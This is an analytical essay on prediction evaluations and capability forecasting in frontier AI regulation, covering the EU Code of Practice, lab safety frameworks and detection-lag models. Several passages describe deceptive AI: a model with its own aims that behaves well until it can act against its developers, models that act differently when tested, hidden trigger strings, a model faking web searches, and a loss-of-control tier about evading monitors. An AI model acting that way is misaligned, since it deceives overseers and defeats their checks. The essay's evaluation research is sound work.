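Hubinger objects that a developer can make good predictions about its model with very little understanding of it. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, he notes that someone who wanted to predict a language model's behaviour in general would probably do best to study text from the web, since the model learned to imitate it.

In the discussion of the proposed ban, he imagined a very capable model that has its own aims and predicts web text almost perfectly during training because doing so serves them. A developer could predict this model's output by becoming good at predicting web text. Those predictions would be accurate until the model had a real opportunity to act against its developers, which no set of tests can include, and then they would fail completely.

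One difficulty is that a mean Brier score measures how well the developer predicts typical cases, but safety may depend on the worst case. Hubinger argued that a test of understanding based on average performance over a narrow range of situations has much the same weakness as ordinary behavioural testing. The ban's proposer replied that very precise predictions would require some knowledge of the model's internal workings, but accepted that passing the test would not prove a model safe.

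The objection is weaker for predictions about capability, since a model can't easily hide an ability when testers train it on the task. Hubinger explained in a follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), that such training can't reveal a propensity, because it no longer shows what the model would have done by default. A regulator can therefore trust test results about hacking ability more than test results about honesty.

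**The best reply to Hubinger is that failing a prediction test is informative even if passing one is not.** A developer that can't predict its model's results on ordinary tests has no good basis for claiming to know what the model will do in stranger situations. Suppose half of all developers understand their models well enough, and that these developers pass the test 95% of the time while the others pass 60% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that a developer understands its model from 50% to only 61%, but a fail lowers it to 11%.

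This reply depends on the test being passable. If the regulator's limits were so strict that developers with good understanding passed 50% of the time and the others 40%, a fail would lower the probability that a developer has good understanding only from 50% to 45%. The regulator should first try the test on a small, well-studied model, with people who know that model well. If they also fail, a developer's failure is only weak evidence of poor understanding.

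Hubinger feared that a weak standard could become synonymous with safety, leaving companies with little reason to do more. A regulator should therefore count a poor grade against releasing a model, but shouldn't let a good grade replace any other safeguard.

### Running more tests instead

Chan concedes that the developer might be justified in trusting the model despite being surprised by some individual results, if a wider range of tests were also reassuring.

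Predictions still add information that test results alone don't provide. Suppose two developers each run 200 further tests, and each model behaves safely in 198 of them. The first developer predicted both of its model's failures. The second also predicted two failures, but in tests its model passed, and it missed the two that occurred. Their results look equally good, but the second developer has less reason to think it knows where the next failure will be.

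Predicting results also adds almost no work when a developer already plans to run the tests, because staff only have to write down what they expect first. Chan encourages developers to try this internally, varying how much time, information and computing power the predictors get. A regulator's version takes far more work because it needs secret tests, supervised sessions and a control group.

That expense is worthwhile only if the grades differ between developers or between models, and Chan worries that they may not. If everyone predicted equally badly, it would be useful to learn this once, because it would show that nobody's assurances about untested behaviour deserve much trust. But repeating the test for each new release would be pointless.

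### Cheating and gaming

The simplest way to cheat is to run the tests and present the results as predictions. Developers have the strongest reason to do this when a licence depends on the grade. Supervising the staff during the session doesn't help if they ran the same tests the week before, so the regulator has to write new tests and keep them secret until the session begins.

If the developer runs the tests after making its predictions, it could also adjust the results to match. The regulator can avoid this by running the tests itself, although Chan notes that it may lack the expertise and resources.

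A developer could also change the model to pass the test. One commenter on the proposed ban suggested that a company could train its model to be very simple unless a prompt contained a secret string, and compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Another pointed out that a model could be trained to follow basic word statistics just closely enough to pass. Under Chan's version, a developer could train its model to refuse anything that resembles the tests and then predict failure every time. A control group helps with this because outsiders who had seen the developer's first results would probably predict the refusals too.

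A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Even honest and accurate predictions of its test results would then be weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

Grading that penalizes underestimates of a danger more heavily than overestimates can encourage developers to exaggerate dishonestly. Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind the predictions, or looking for developers that consistently overestimate across several evaluations.

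### How predictable behaviour has been

Chan's proposal assumes that results on one set of tests help predict results on another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* by fine-tuning five models, which means training them further, on a small set of examples of bad behavior. Some examples contained unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and others contained sycophantic answers, which flatter users or agree with their mistakes. They then measured how often each model behaved the same way on other subjects, such as cooking or home repairs.

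The two rates followed a simple pattern:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The constants α and β depend on the two subjects. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.7, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would be predicted to give unsafe advice about home repairs about 31% of the time. If it gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time, the predicted rate for home repairs would be 58%.

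To test the pattern, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four of the models and used it to predict the fifth. They repeated this for every model and pair of subjects. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the fifth model's average. A negative value means the predictions were worse than that guess.

| Behaviour | Number of tests | Median R² | Negative values | Median error |
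|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice | 50 | 0.67 | 7 | 10.1 percentage points |
| Sycophancy | 40 | 0.94 | 0 | 9.9 percentage points |

The errors in percentage points were almost the same for both behaviours, so R² was probably higher for sycophancy because its rates varied more. The worst R² was −6.81, for OLMo-3-7B trained on sports advice and tested on cooking questions. Its unsafe rate on cooking barely changed between training runs, so predicting the average each time would have given very small errors, while the line's predictions were off by about 14 percentage points.

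This is good evidence that some behaviour is predictable, but an error of 10 points is too large if the regulator needs to know whether a model gives dangerous advice 1% or 10% of the time. The models were also fairly small, and the researchers had deliberately trained them to behave badly.

The definition of "unsafe" made an even bigger difference. When Mukherjee and colleagues graded the same medical and home-repair answers in two ways, one method classed 25.4% of them as unsafe and the other only 4.3%. A developer could understand its model well and still fail a prediction evaluation because it misunderstood the grader. The regulator should therefore show the developer's staff some graded examples before they make their predictions.

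Anyone with results from the other models could have drawn these lines, so predictions that merely follow them don't demonstrate special knowledge. But the researchers also compared models in which they had updated only the last three layers with models in which they had updated only the first three. When both gave unsafe answers on the training subject at least half the time, and at nearly the same rate, the models with updates to the last layers typically gave unsafe answers on other subjects 28 percentage points less often. A developer would know which layers it had updated and an outsider might not, so the developer could use this difference to beat the control group.

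In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) show how strong an outside baseline can be. They used nine behavioural tests, each with many conditions, and measured how well different methods predicted which conditions would produce the most of a behaviour. In the sycophancy test, for instance, each condition was a school or university subject, and the score was how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. They compared predictions with results using a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

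| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's own account, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own prediction after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Another model's prediction, using the target model's past results | 0.28 |
| The average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The average of other models' behaviour, which uses no information about the model in question, was clearly the best predictor. A correlation of 0.4 between a developer's predictions and the results therefore wouldn't show that the developer understands its model, because it would have done better by copying the average of its competitors' models. Asking the model doesn't solve this either. Its answers about itself were no more accurate than answers about AI agents in general, and they understated harmful behaviour.

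Whether a developer can show special knowledge depends heavily on the test. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliably measurable variation was specific to each model. On a capability test, the figure was only about 4%, because the models mostly did poorly on the same subjects, so a developer has almost no room to predict better than outsiders. On tests of whether AI agents violate the policies they are given, the figure was up to about 97%.

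On one of those agent tests, no method achieved a correlation above 0.24, and the average of other models' results was useless as a predictor, even though such tests might seem ideal for a prediction evaluation. This supports Chan's worry that everyone may be similarly bad at predicting the behaviour that differs most between models. However, Blandfort and Pawar tested only AI predictors and statistical baselines. Human developers might do better because they know about a model's training data and past failures.

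### What laboratories have tried

**No regulator or AI laboratory is publicly known to have run a prediction evaluation as Chan describes it.** OpenAI took an early step in that direction when it recorded predictions before it finished training GPT-4, but it chose the tests and graded the predictions itself.

OpenAI has since come closer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers forecast how often new models will misbehave in ChatGPT. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. They use the share of these replies that contain each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast of its rate after release. OpenAI says it has started using the method in its pre-release safety reviews.

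For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered their hypotheses and made forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed the forecasts before looking at data from real use, but made them with a method they had changed after the model's release.

The method predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. Across several releases, the researchers could compare the two in 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method got the direction right in 12 cases, and the usual tests in seven.

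For GPT-5.4, the simulation's average log score was no better than that of a simpler baseline, which predicted that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many of the rates had barely changed. Of the 11 that had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecast was closer than the baseline's for eight.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product. They calculate that if the simulation had matched the product perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

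OpenAI's researchers made their forecasts by running the new model on realistic conversations, which Chan's rules forbid. Their success shows that they have a useful way to measure behaviour, but not that anyone at OpenAI could have predicted the results from understanding the model. OpenAI also chose the categories, designed the graders and scored its own forecasts.

However, OpenAI compared its forecasts with what happened in real use, while Chan's version can only approximate real use with a second set of tests. A regulator could combine the two by asking a developer to register its forecasts before release and having an independent body check them against real conversations afterwards.

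Outsiders could make forecasts to compare with the developer's. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. Independent testers with early access to a model could make similar forecasts, although they usually wouldn't see the model's hidden reasoning. If the developer's forecasts were no more accurate than theirs, its private data and knowledge of the model would not have improved its predictions.

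## What regulators and developers ask for now

The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to estimate when they will pass the risk thresholds they have set for themselves. This is the closest official practice comes to a prediction evaluation.

### The duty to estimate a date

A company that signs the Code's safety chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it assesses and limits the risks from its models. The framework contains the company's systemic risk tiers and, under Measure 1.1, its estimate of when it will pass the highest tier that any of its models has reached. In the text published by the European Commission, the tiers must describe model capabilities, be measurable and include at least one tier that the model has not reached, so there should always be a next tier to forecast.

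A company can use other criteria if tiers don't suit a particular risk, and then it doesn't have to give an estimate. This exception doesn't cover the four risks that the Code names: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

The company has to justify its estimate, but it can give a bare range of dates, such as "between mid-2027 and 2030", instead of a probability distribution. Nobody could score such a range properly without knowing how confident the company was that it contained the date. The measure also doesn't define when a company "has" a model beyond the tier, which could be when it finishes training the model or only when its testers confirm the capability.

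Signatories reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework is inadequate. They give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, an unredacted copy of each version within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office could therefore compare each estimate with what happened later, though none of these measures calls for that comparison.

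Forecasts also play a part in other measures:

| Measure | Where a forecast comes in |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | "Forecasting of general trends" is one of the listed ways to gather information about a risk |
| 3.5 | Companies make their best efforts to gather information for their date estimates by monitoring released models |
| 4.1 | The safety margin allows for capability gains after the assessment and for other uncertainties, such as how accurate similar assessments have been |
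| 4.2 | Companies take action if a risk will foreseeably become unacceptable soon |
| 6.1 | Security goals take account of the capabilities that companies expect their models to have |

Measure 3.1 gives algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data and energy use as examples of trends to forecast. These are inputs to AI development, so a forecaster would still have to predict test results from them. Forecasting is also only one of the methods the measure suggests, and a company could rely on literature reviews and expert interviews instead. But whatever information it gathers has to inform the design of its tests. For example, if its forecasts suggest that next year's model will solve nearly everything in its hacking test, the company has a reason to start building a harder one now.

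Under Measure 4.2, a company that forecasts an unacceptable risk has to deal with it before going ahead, which gives the company a reason to predict that the risk will arrive later. According to the Code's recitals, the AI Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change. This protects companies whose honest forecasts turn out to be wrong, but it also gives careless forecasters little reason to improve.

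It is unclear how closely anyone at the AI Office would read the estimates. When the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier of AI development" and recommended a foresight unit to do this.

### A voluntary code with legal weight

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds companies either way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission page, says the safety chapter concerns the few companies that have the most advanced models and face extra obligations under Article 55 of the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*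 (2025).

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the obligations the chapter covers. It has to find another way to show that it complies. Since the duty to estimate dates comes from the Code, a company that hasn't signed may have no forecasting duty. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

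The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that such access is necessary but not sufficient, because companies still partly define what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

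Her criticism applies to the date estimates too. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One sets its next tier slightly above what its model can do and predicts reaching it within six months, while the other sets its next tier far higher and predicts five years. Both forecasts could be honest and accurate, but the second would make its company look much safer. A regulator should therefore read each estimate alongside the tier's definition and ask what the model might be able to do before it reaches that tier.

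Because the AI Office has the power to run evaluations, it could also try out Chan's idea with fairly little extra work, by asking developers to predict the results of tests it already plans to run.

### The proposal to pool forecasts

The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which exists to help signatories apply the Code consistently. At its meeting on 27 March 2026, the Taskforce discussed having companies submit forecasts twice a year, to be pooled and anonymised. It did not settle how often companies should forecast or how taking part would relate to compliance with the Code.

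Anonymous forecasts can provide early warning, but they can't show which developers understand their models. The AI Office could get both benefits by keeping the individual answers, scoring them privately and publishing only the combined forecast. Anonymity presumably makes companies more willing to take part, since a precise date could reveal their release plans to competitors.

Pooling companies' forecasts is useful only if every company is predicting the same event. Under Measure 1.1, each company predicts when it will pass the highest tier it has already reached. Suppose one company has reached its first tier and sees a 70% chance of reaching the second within a year, while another has reached its second tier and sees a 10% chance of reaching the third. The average, 40%, isn't the probability of any particular event. The companies would have to agree on a threshold, such as a score on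 a named hacking test.

If the AI Office took the median of the companies' answers, it could hide the chance that at least one company will cross a threshold, which a government preparing for the first dangerous model needs to know. Suppose five companies estimate their own chances of crossing a shared threshold within a year, and four say 10% while the fifth says 60%. The median is 10%. But if the fifth company's estimate is right, the probability that at least one company crosses is at least 60%. If the other four estimates are also right and the outcomes are independent, it is 74% (1 − 0.9⁴ × 0.4). The AI Office could publish all five answers without names, although people in the industry might guess who gave the highest one.

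Twice a year may also not be often enough. Suppose forecasts are due in January and July, and in February a company discovers a training method that will take it past the threshold in August. The pool wouldn't show this until July, a month before the company passes the threshold. Asking companies to report large changes immediately would help more than adding a third regular date.

Measure 1.1 allows a company's estimate to take into account "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". This most naturally means that a pooled forecast can support a company's own estimate but can't replace it, because the company still has to justify the date it gives. If taking part in the pool were enough to comply, a company could submit a careless number and rely on the others to forecast carefully.

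The Taskforce met again on 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes an AI Office presentation on how data about the use of released models can inform risk assessments. Under Measure 3.5, data from this monitoring should also inform the date estimates. CADE's account doesn't mention forecasts, so the proposal may still be waiting for a decision.

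### What the companies have written

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of the framework it keeps under the Code. It defines three tiers each for cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It contains no estimate of when OpenAI will reach any tier and no commitment to forecast test results. The full framework, which the AI Office receives but the public doesn't see, may contain such an estimate.

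The summary gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, so there is no crossing to predict for that risk. OpenAI thinks it may be better able to address manipulation by monitoring released models than by testing them beforehand. Whenever a model reaches the third tier for one of the other risks, OpenAI will likewise have to define a fourth before it can estimate when its models will reach it.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force in 2025, let the company keep its existing safeguards for a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. Because further training and better elicitation can improve a model after it is tested, the policy had staff informally forecast whether test results would rise before the next full round of testing. These forecasts covered a short period, and informal forecasts are hard to score.

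Anthropic has since replaced that policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that the new version relaxed this promise. A company that has to stop at a threshold has its own strong reason to predict when it will get there, and relaxing the promise weakened that reason.

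The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 is built around a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The roadmap sets goals for Anthropic's own safety work. In April, for instance, Anthropic announced that it had launched ambitious research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Goals like these help outsiders judge whether safeguards are on schedule, but the schedule also has to be compared with a forecast of when models will need them. The current policy may not include the forecasting step from the earlier version. An estimate might also appear in the separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic publishes to meet a California law.

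In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind instead planned to run early-warning tests often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level of capability. Deciding how often is enough also requires a forecast. If the company tests every three months but a model can go from the warning level to the critical level in two, the warning may come too late. The framework had reached version 3.0 by September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

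Google DeepMind has also published forecasts by outside experts, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), but as a research exercise and not as an official estimate of when the company would pass its next tier.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a template for companies that want to publish an estimate. It has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the time until the company passes its highest tier, followed by the company's justification, assumptions and main uncertainties. An estimate in this form is easy to grade with the quantile score, provided everyone can agree on when the company passed the tier.

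Suppose a company fills in 4, 10 and 30 months, and the crossing comes after six months. The three quantile scores are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, 0.5 × 4 = 2 and 0.1 × 24 = 2.4, an average of 1.5 months. A company that filled in 12, 24 and 60 months would score 5.4, 9 and 5.4, an average of 6.6. Lower is better, so the first company did much better, though it also expected the crossing later than it came.

### A tier that nobody can score

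The grading only works if people can tell when a model has reached the tier. OpenAI's third tier for loss of control describes a model that is "superior to the most expert humans in executing most complex projects". The model must also be able to work autonomously for "extended, sustained periods of time" and be stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control.

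Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that OpenAI will have such a model by the end of 2027, and another gives 20%. By then, the best model beats leading experts on 24 of 40 difficult projects, works for three days before it needs help, and gets past the monitors in half its attempts. One judge decides this is enough for the third tier. Another objects that three days is not a sustained period and that monitors that catch half of all attempts are still useful.

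The forecasters' Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.64 if the first judge decides, and the reverse if the second does. Both judges have the same facts about the model, so the scores would depend on how the judge interprets a few adjectives. OpenAI could also change the wording before the deadline, since it describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

OpenAI may well have more precise criteria internally. It sets scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a tier, but the public summary doesn't give the numbers. The final decision is also a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that it had. This caution is sensible, but it means that anyone forecasting OpenAI's decision has to predict how cautious the company will be as well as what its model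 can do.

METR's example shows how to define a tier that a test can check. A model reaches the AI research tier if it succeeds half the time on realistic machine-learning projects that take human experts at least eight hours. Someone writing a forecasting question about this tier would still have to specify the tasks, the harness and the budget. The eight-hour threshold also needs updating as models improve. Even METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on its general set of tasks was above eight hours, so a company writing this tier today would probably need longer projects.

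But a model can also reach METR's tier by more than doubling the speed of machine-learning researchers' work. A model could do this without meeting the other condition, and measuring the speedup would take a study of people at work. A forecast for the tier therefore has to cover both conditions.

Whether a model has reached METR's biological tier is harder to settle. METR presumes that it has if it does about as well on biology benchmarks as certain models from 2025, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise. Active Site's trial, which found no significant benefit for novices, might count as such evidence, but a company could equally argue that the trial was too small or that newer models are better. A forecaster would have to guess which view the company would take.

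Precise thresholds also have a drawback, because benchmark scores, as METR cautions, don't map clearly to real-world harm. A company could reasonably keep a broad description of the threshold for its own decisions and also forecast a numerical proxy for it.

Suppose a company gives a 60% chance that a model will reach a stated score by the deadline. It also gives a 70% chance that it will declare that the tier has been reached if a model gets that score, and a 10% chance if none does. The overall chance of a declaration is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 46%. Outsiders could grade the 60% forecast using only the test result. They could also see how closely the company thinks the score tracks the danger, and ask for an explanation if a model reached the score and the company declared nothing.

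## Acting on a forecast before the result is known

A company that sees a 30% chance of a dangerous capability still has to decide whether to prepare for it. Preparing costs money and may prove unnecessary, but waiting may leave the company with a dangerous model and no safeguards. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for such decisions.

### When to prepare

Let C be the cost of preparing, L the loss that preparation would avert if a model crosses the threshold, and p the probability of a crossing. Preparing costs C whatever happens. Waiting costs L if a model crosses and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is pL. Preparing is cheaper when pL is greater than C:

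prepare if p > C / L

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) applies the rule to choices such as whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. If preparing costs 1 and would avert a loss, L, of 10, the company should prepare when the probability exceeds 10%. The average loss from waiting is 3 at a probability of 30%, which is more than the cost of preparing, but 0.5 at 5%, which is less. L includes only the loss that preparation would prevent, so if safeguards would stop half the damage, L falls to 5 and the cut-off rises to 20%.

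With a 10% cut-off, most preparations will be unnecessary. A company that starts work whenever the probability is 15% will find in 85 of 100 cases that no model crossed the threshold. Preparing still costs less overall, because over those 100 cases it costs 100, while waiting costs 150.

Sometimes the forecast makes no difference to the decision. If the loss is 10,000 times the cost, the cut-off is 0.01%, and hardly any forecaster could justify a lower probability, so the company should prepare without waiting for a forecast. A forecast is worth getting only if it could plausibly fall on either side of C/L.

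Palmer and Richardson measure a forecast's value on a scale where 0 means no better than knowing the long-run frequency and 1 means perfect. Suppose models cross 20 of 100 thresholds, preparing for a threshold to be crossed costs 1, and being unprepared when it is crossed costs 10. Someone who knows only the long-run frequency prepares every time, at a cost of 100, while a perfect forecaster prepares only for the 20 crossings, at a cost of 20. A real forecaster gives 60 thresholds a 5% chance of being crossed, and models cross three of them. The forecaster gives the other 40 a 42.5% chance, and models cross 17. Preparing for only those 40 costs 40, and the three unprepared crossings cost 30. The total is 70, so the forecast's value is (100 − 70)/(100 − 20), or 0.375.

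Averaged over all ratios of cost to loss, this value equals the Brier skill score measured against the long-run frequency. A forecaster with a better Brier score is therefore more useful on average, though not necessarily to a company with one particular ratio. A prediction of "no crossing" is much less useful than a probability because it could mean 2% or 40%, and a company with a cut-off of 10% would act at 40% but not at 2%.

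### Looking far enough ahead

If safeguards take six months to build, a company needs a forecast that looks at least six months ahead. Suppose it puts the chance of a model crossing the threshold at 3% within three months, 8% within six and 20% within nine. If it looks only three months ahead, it will base its decision on the 3% figure and wait to start building them.

If the company reviews its plans every three months, it should look nine months ahead. Work that starts today will be ready in month six, and work that starts at the next review will be ready in month nine. The chance of a crossing between those dates is 12%, which gives an expected loss of 1.2. This is more than the cost of the work, which is 1, so starting now is better even if waiting would save that whole cost. Starting now would also shorten the unprotected period if a model crossed before month six.

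A company can instead set an alarm below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of eight hours and the company wants six months' warning. If horizons double every seven months, they grow by a factor of 1.8 in six months, so the alarm should go off at about 4.4 hours. If they double every four months, it should go off at about 2.8 hours.

### What a badly calibrated forecast costs

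Suppose a forecaster gives models a 5% chance of crossing each of 100 thresholds, and they cross 20. The company waits each time and loses 200, when preparing every time would have cost 100. If the forecaster says 20% and models cross only five, the company spends 100 on preparation, when waiting would have cost 50. Forecasting 30% when the true chance is 60% adds no cost, because the company prepares either way.

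When preparing takes little effort compared with the harm it could prevent, forecasts that are too low do more damage than forecasts that are too high, and forecasts of AI benchmark scores have mostly been too low. For example, the experts' forecasts in the biorisk study would have given a company little reason to hurry when a model was only months away from matching the virologists.

A company can correct for a forecaster's known bias. If the forecaster's past 5% forecasts came true 20% of the time, the company should treat the next 5% forecast as 20%, provided the forecaster's record contains enough independent questions.

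Anyone acting on a forecast should be especially careful with a probability of zero, because it implies that preparing is never worthwhile, however large the loss. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, found this problem in a UK Met Office tool that used the share of 51 weather simulations showing heavy rain as the probability of heavy rain. They added one imaginary simulation to each of eight rainfall categories, so that a category with no simulations got a probability of 1 in 59, or about 2%. They found that relying on the raw simulations led to higher losses.

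False alarms do further harm if they lead people to stop acting on warnings. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith let q be the chance that someone acts on a warning. The expected cost after a warning is then qC + (1 − q)pL. With a 30% chance of a crossing and a q of 50%, this is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, twice the cost if everyone acted. A constant q doesn't change the 10% cut-off, but if each false alarm lowers q, the forecaster has a reason to save warnings for more likely events. Economou and colleagues mention an argument that false alarms need not damage trust if people understand the basis for the warning. This is a good reason to publish the probability and the cut-off with each warning.

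### Which actions a forecast can justify

A company usually has options between full preparation and none. Suppose it can also spend 0.2 on designing safeguards and testing more often, which would halve the loss from a crossing to 5. Doing nothing then has the lowest expected cost when the probability of a crossing is below 4%, the partial step when it is between 4% and 16%, and full preparation when it is above 16%. Having the partial step available means the company acts at a lower probability but waits for a higher one before preparing fully.

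| Action | Is a forecast enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing more often and building harder tests | Yes | The cost is low, and the results will improve the forecast |
| Building safeguards and tightening security | Usually | The work takes time and will still be useful if the crossing comes late |
| Pausing training or delaying a release | Only if the probability is high | The cost is high, and a wrong forecast is hard to defend |
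| Skipping a test or removing a safeguard | No | A low forecast may be wrong, and a test can check it |

Some companies' rules already allow for acting on forecasts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an OpenAI rule requiring additional safeguards during development for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" its Critical level. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue, so in December it began planning as though each new model could reach its High level. It released the first model that it treated as High in February 2026.

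Pausing is more controversial. One argument for waiting for a measured result is that a pause may make a company lose its lead over competitors and deprive users of a valuable product, and the people affected can reasonably ask for evidence they can check. Outsiders can repeat a test, but they may be unable to examine the judgements behind a forecast.

The economist Abaluck (2026) argues in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* that regulation has to take effect before anyone demonstrates a dangerous capability, because by then a model may already have made a dangerous transition that no test measured. He proposes that AI forecasters with access to every leading developer's code and research notes estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months. Development would pause if an estimate was high and resume once the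 estimated risk of resuming had fallen and stayed low.

Abaluck's proposal has the advantage of stating in advance when a pause would end. But he hasn't determined what probability should trigger one, and he notes that a high forecast shows that some action is needed, but not which action would help. Under the decision rule, a pause that costs 5 and averts a loss of 10 is justified only if the probability of that loss is above 50%. Nobody has a forecasting record that would justify trusting such a figure for disasters that have never happened. Abaluck would first test the forecasters on frequent events, such as release dates and the scores of unreleased models. Until they pass, their forecasts should lead to more testing rather than compulsory pauses.

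*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* recommends basing security measures mainly on demonstrated capabilities, without waiting for widespread use. It also recommends continued investment in research, infrastructure and training, whatever people believe about timelines, because the benefits build up over years.

### How late a test can notice the crossing

A company that waits for a measured result may get it long after the model has crossed the threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this delay. They place danger on a single scale and assume that tests never give false alarms. The testers' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has detected, so it can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the formula is:

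chance that testers have noticed = 1 − e^(−k × d)

Here k is the detection rate and d is how far the model has moved past the threshold. When k is 2, testers have an 86% chance of noticing by the time the model is one unit past the threshold, compared with 39% when k is 0.5.

In the researchers' example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. At the higher detection rate, testers notice the crossing 0.5 steps late on average. At a quarter of that rate, they notice it 1.5 steps late and have nearly a one-in-ten chance of never noticing it.

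The researchers then lower the detection rate to 0.1 for levels above 6, as if the testers lacked the resources to build harder tests. The weaker testers' chance of missing the crossing rises to 40%, yet their average delay falls to 1.27 steps, because the average includes only the crossings they notice and many late detections have become misses. Evaluators who report only their average delay could therefore seem to improve as their tests get worse.

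Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, adds dates and budgets, with these assumptions:

- Models' time horizons double about every seven months from 2025 to 2030.
- A task that takes a person twice as long costs twice as much to run.
- A full evaluation covers tasks from those that the model completes 90% of the time to those that it completes 10% of the time.
- Testers who can't afford the full evaluation drop the hardest tasks first.

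He sets the danger threshold at a time horizon of about two weeks and compares two ways of reading the results. One adds up the success rates, giving harder tasks more weight. The other, METR's method, fits an S-curve to success at each task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A smaller, invented example shows why the choice matters. The threshold is an eight-hour horizon, and the table gives the success rates of a model exactly at that threshold.

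| Task length | Cost | Weight | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 1 | 96% |
| 2 hours | 2 | 2 | 90% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 8 hours | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 16 | 5 | 25% |

The full evaluation needs a budget of 31, and the model's weighted score on it is 8.3, which the testers set as the alarm level. With a budget of 15, they have to drop the 16-hour tasks, and the same model scores only 7.0. A model would then need a horizon of about 13 hours to reach 8.3, which takes another five months at Bova's rate of progress. METR's method would still detect the crossing on time with this budget, because the model completes half of the 8-hour tasks. With a budget of 7, the testers also have to drop the 8-hour tasks, which limits the score to 6, so the alarm can never go off.

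Bova's simulations show the same pattern. The weighted score worked well only with close to a full budget. With smaller budgets, it detected the crossing late and, increasingly often, not at all before 2030. METR's method worked well even with large budget cuts.

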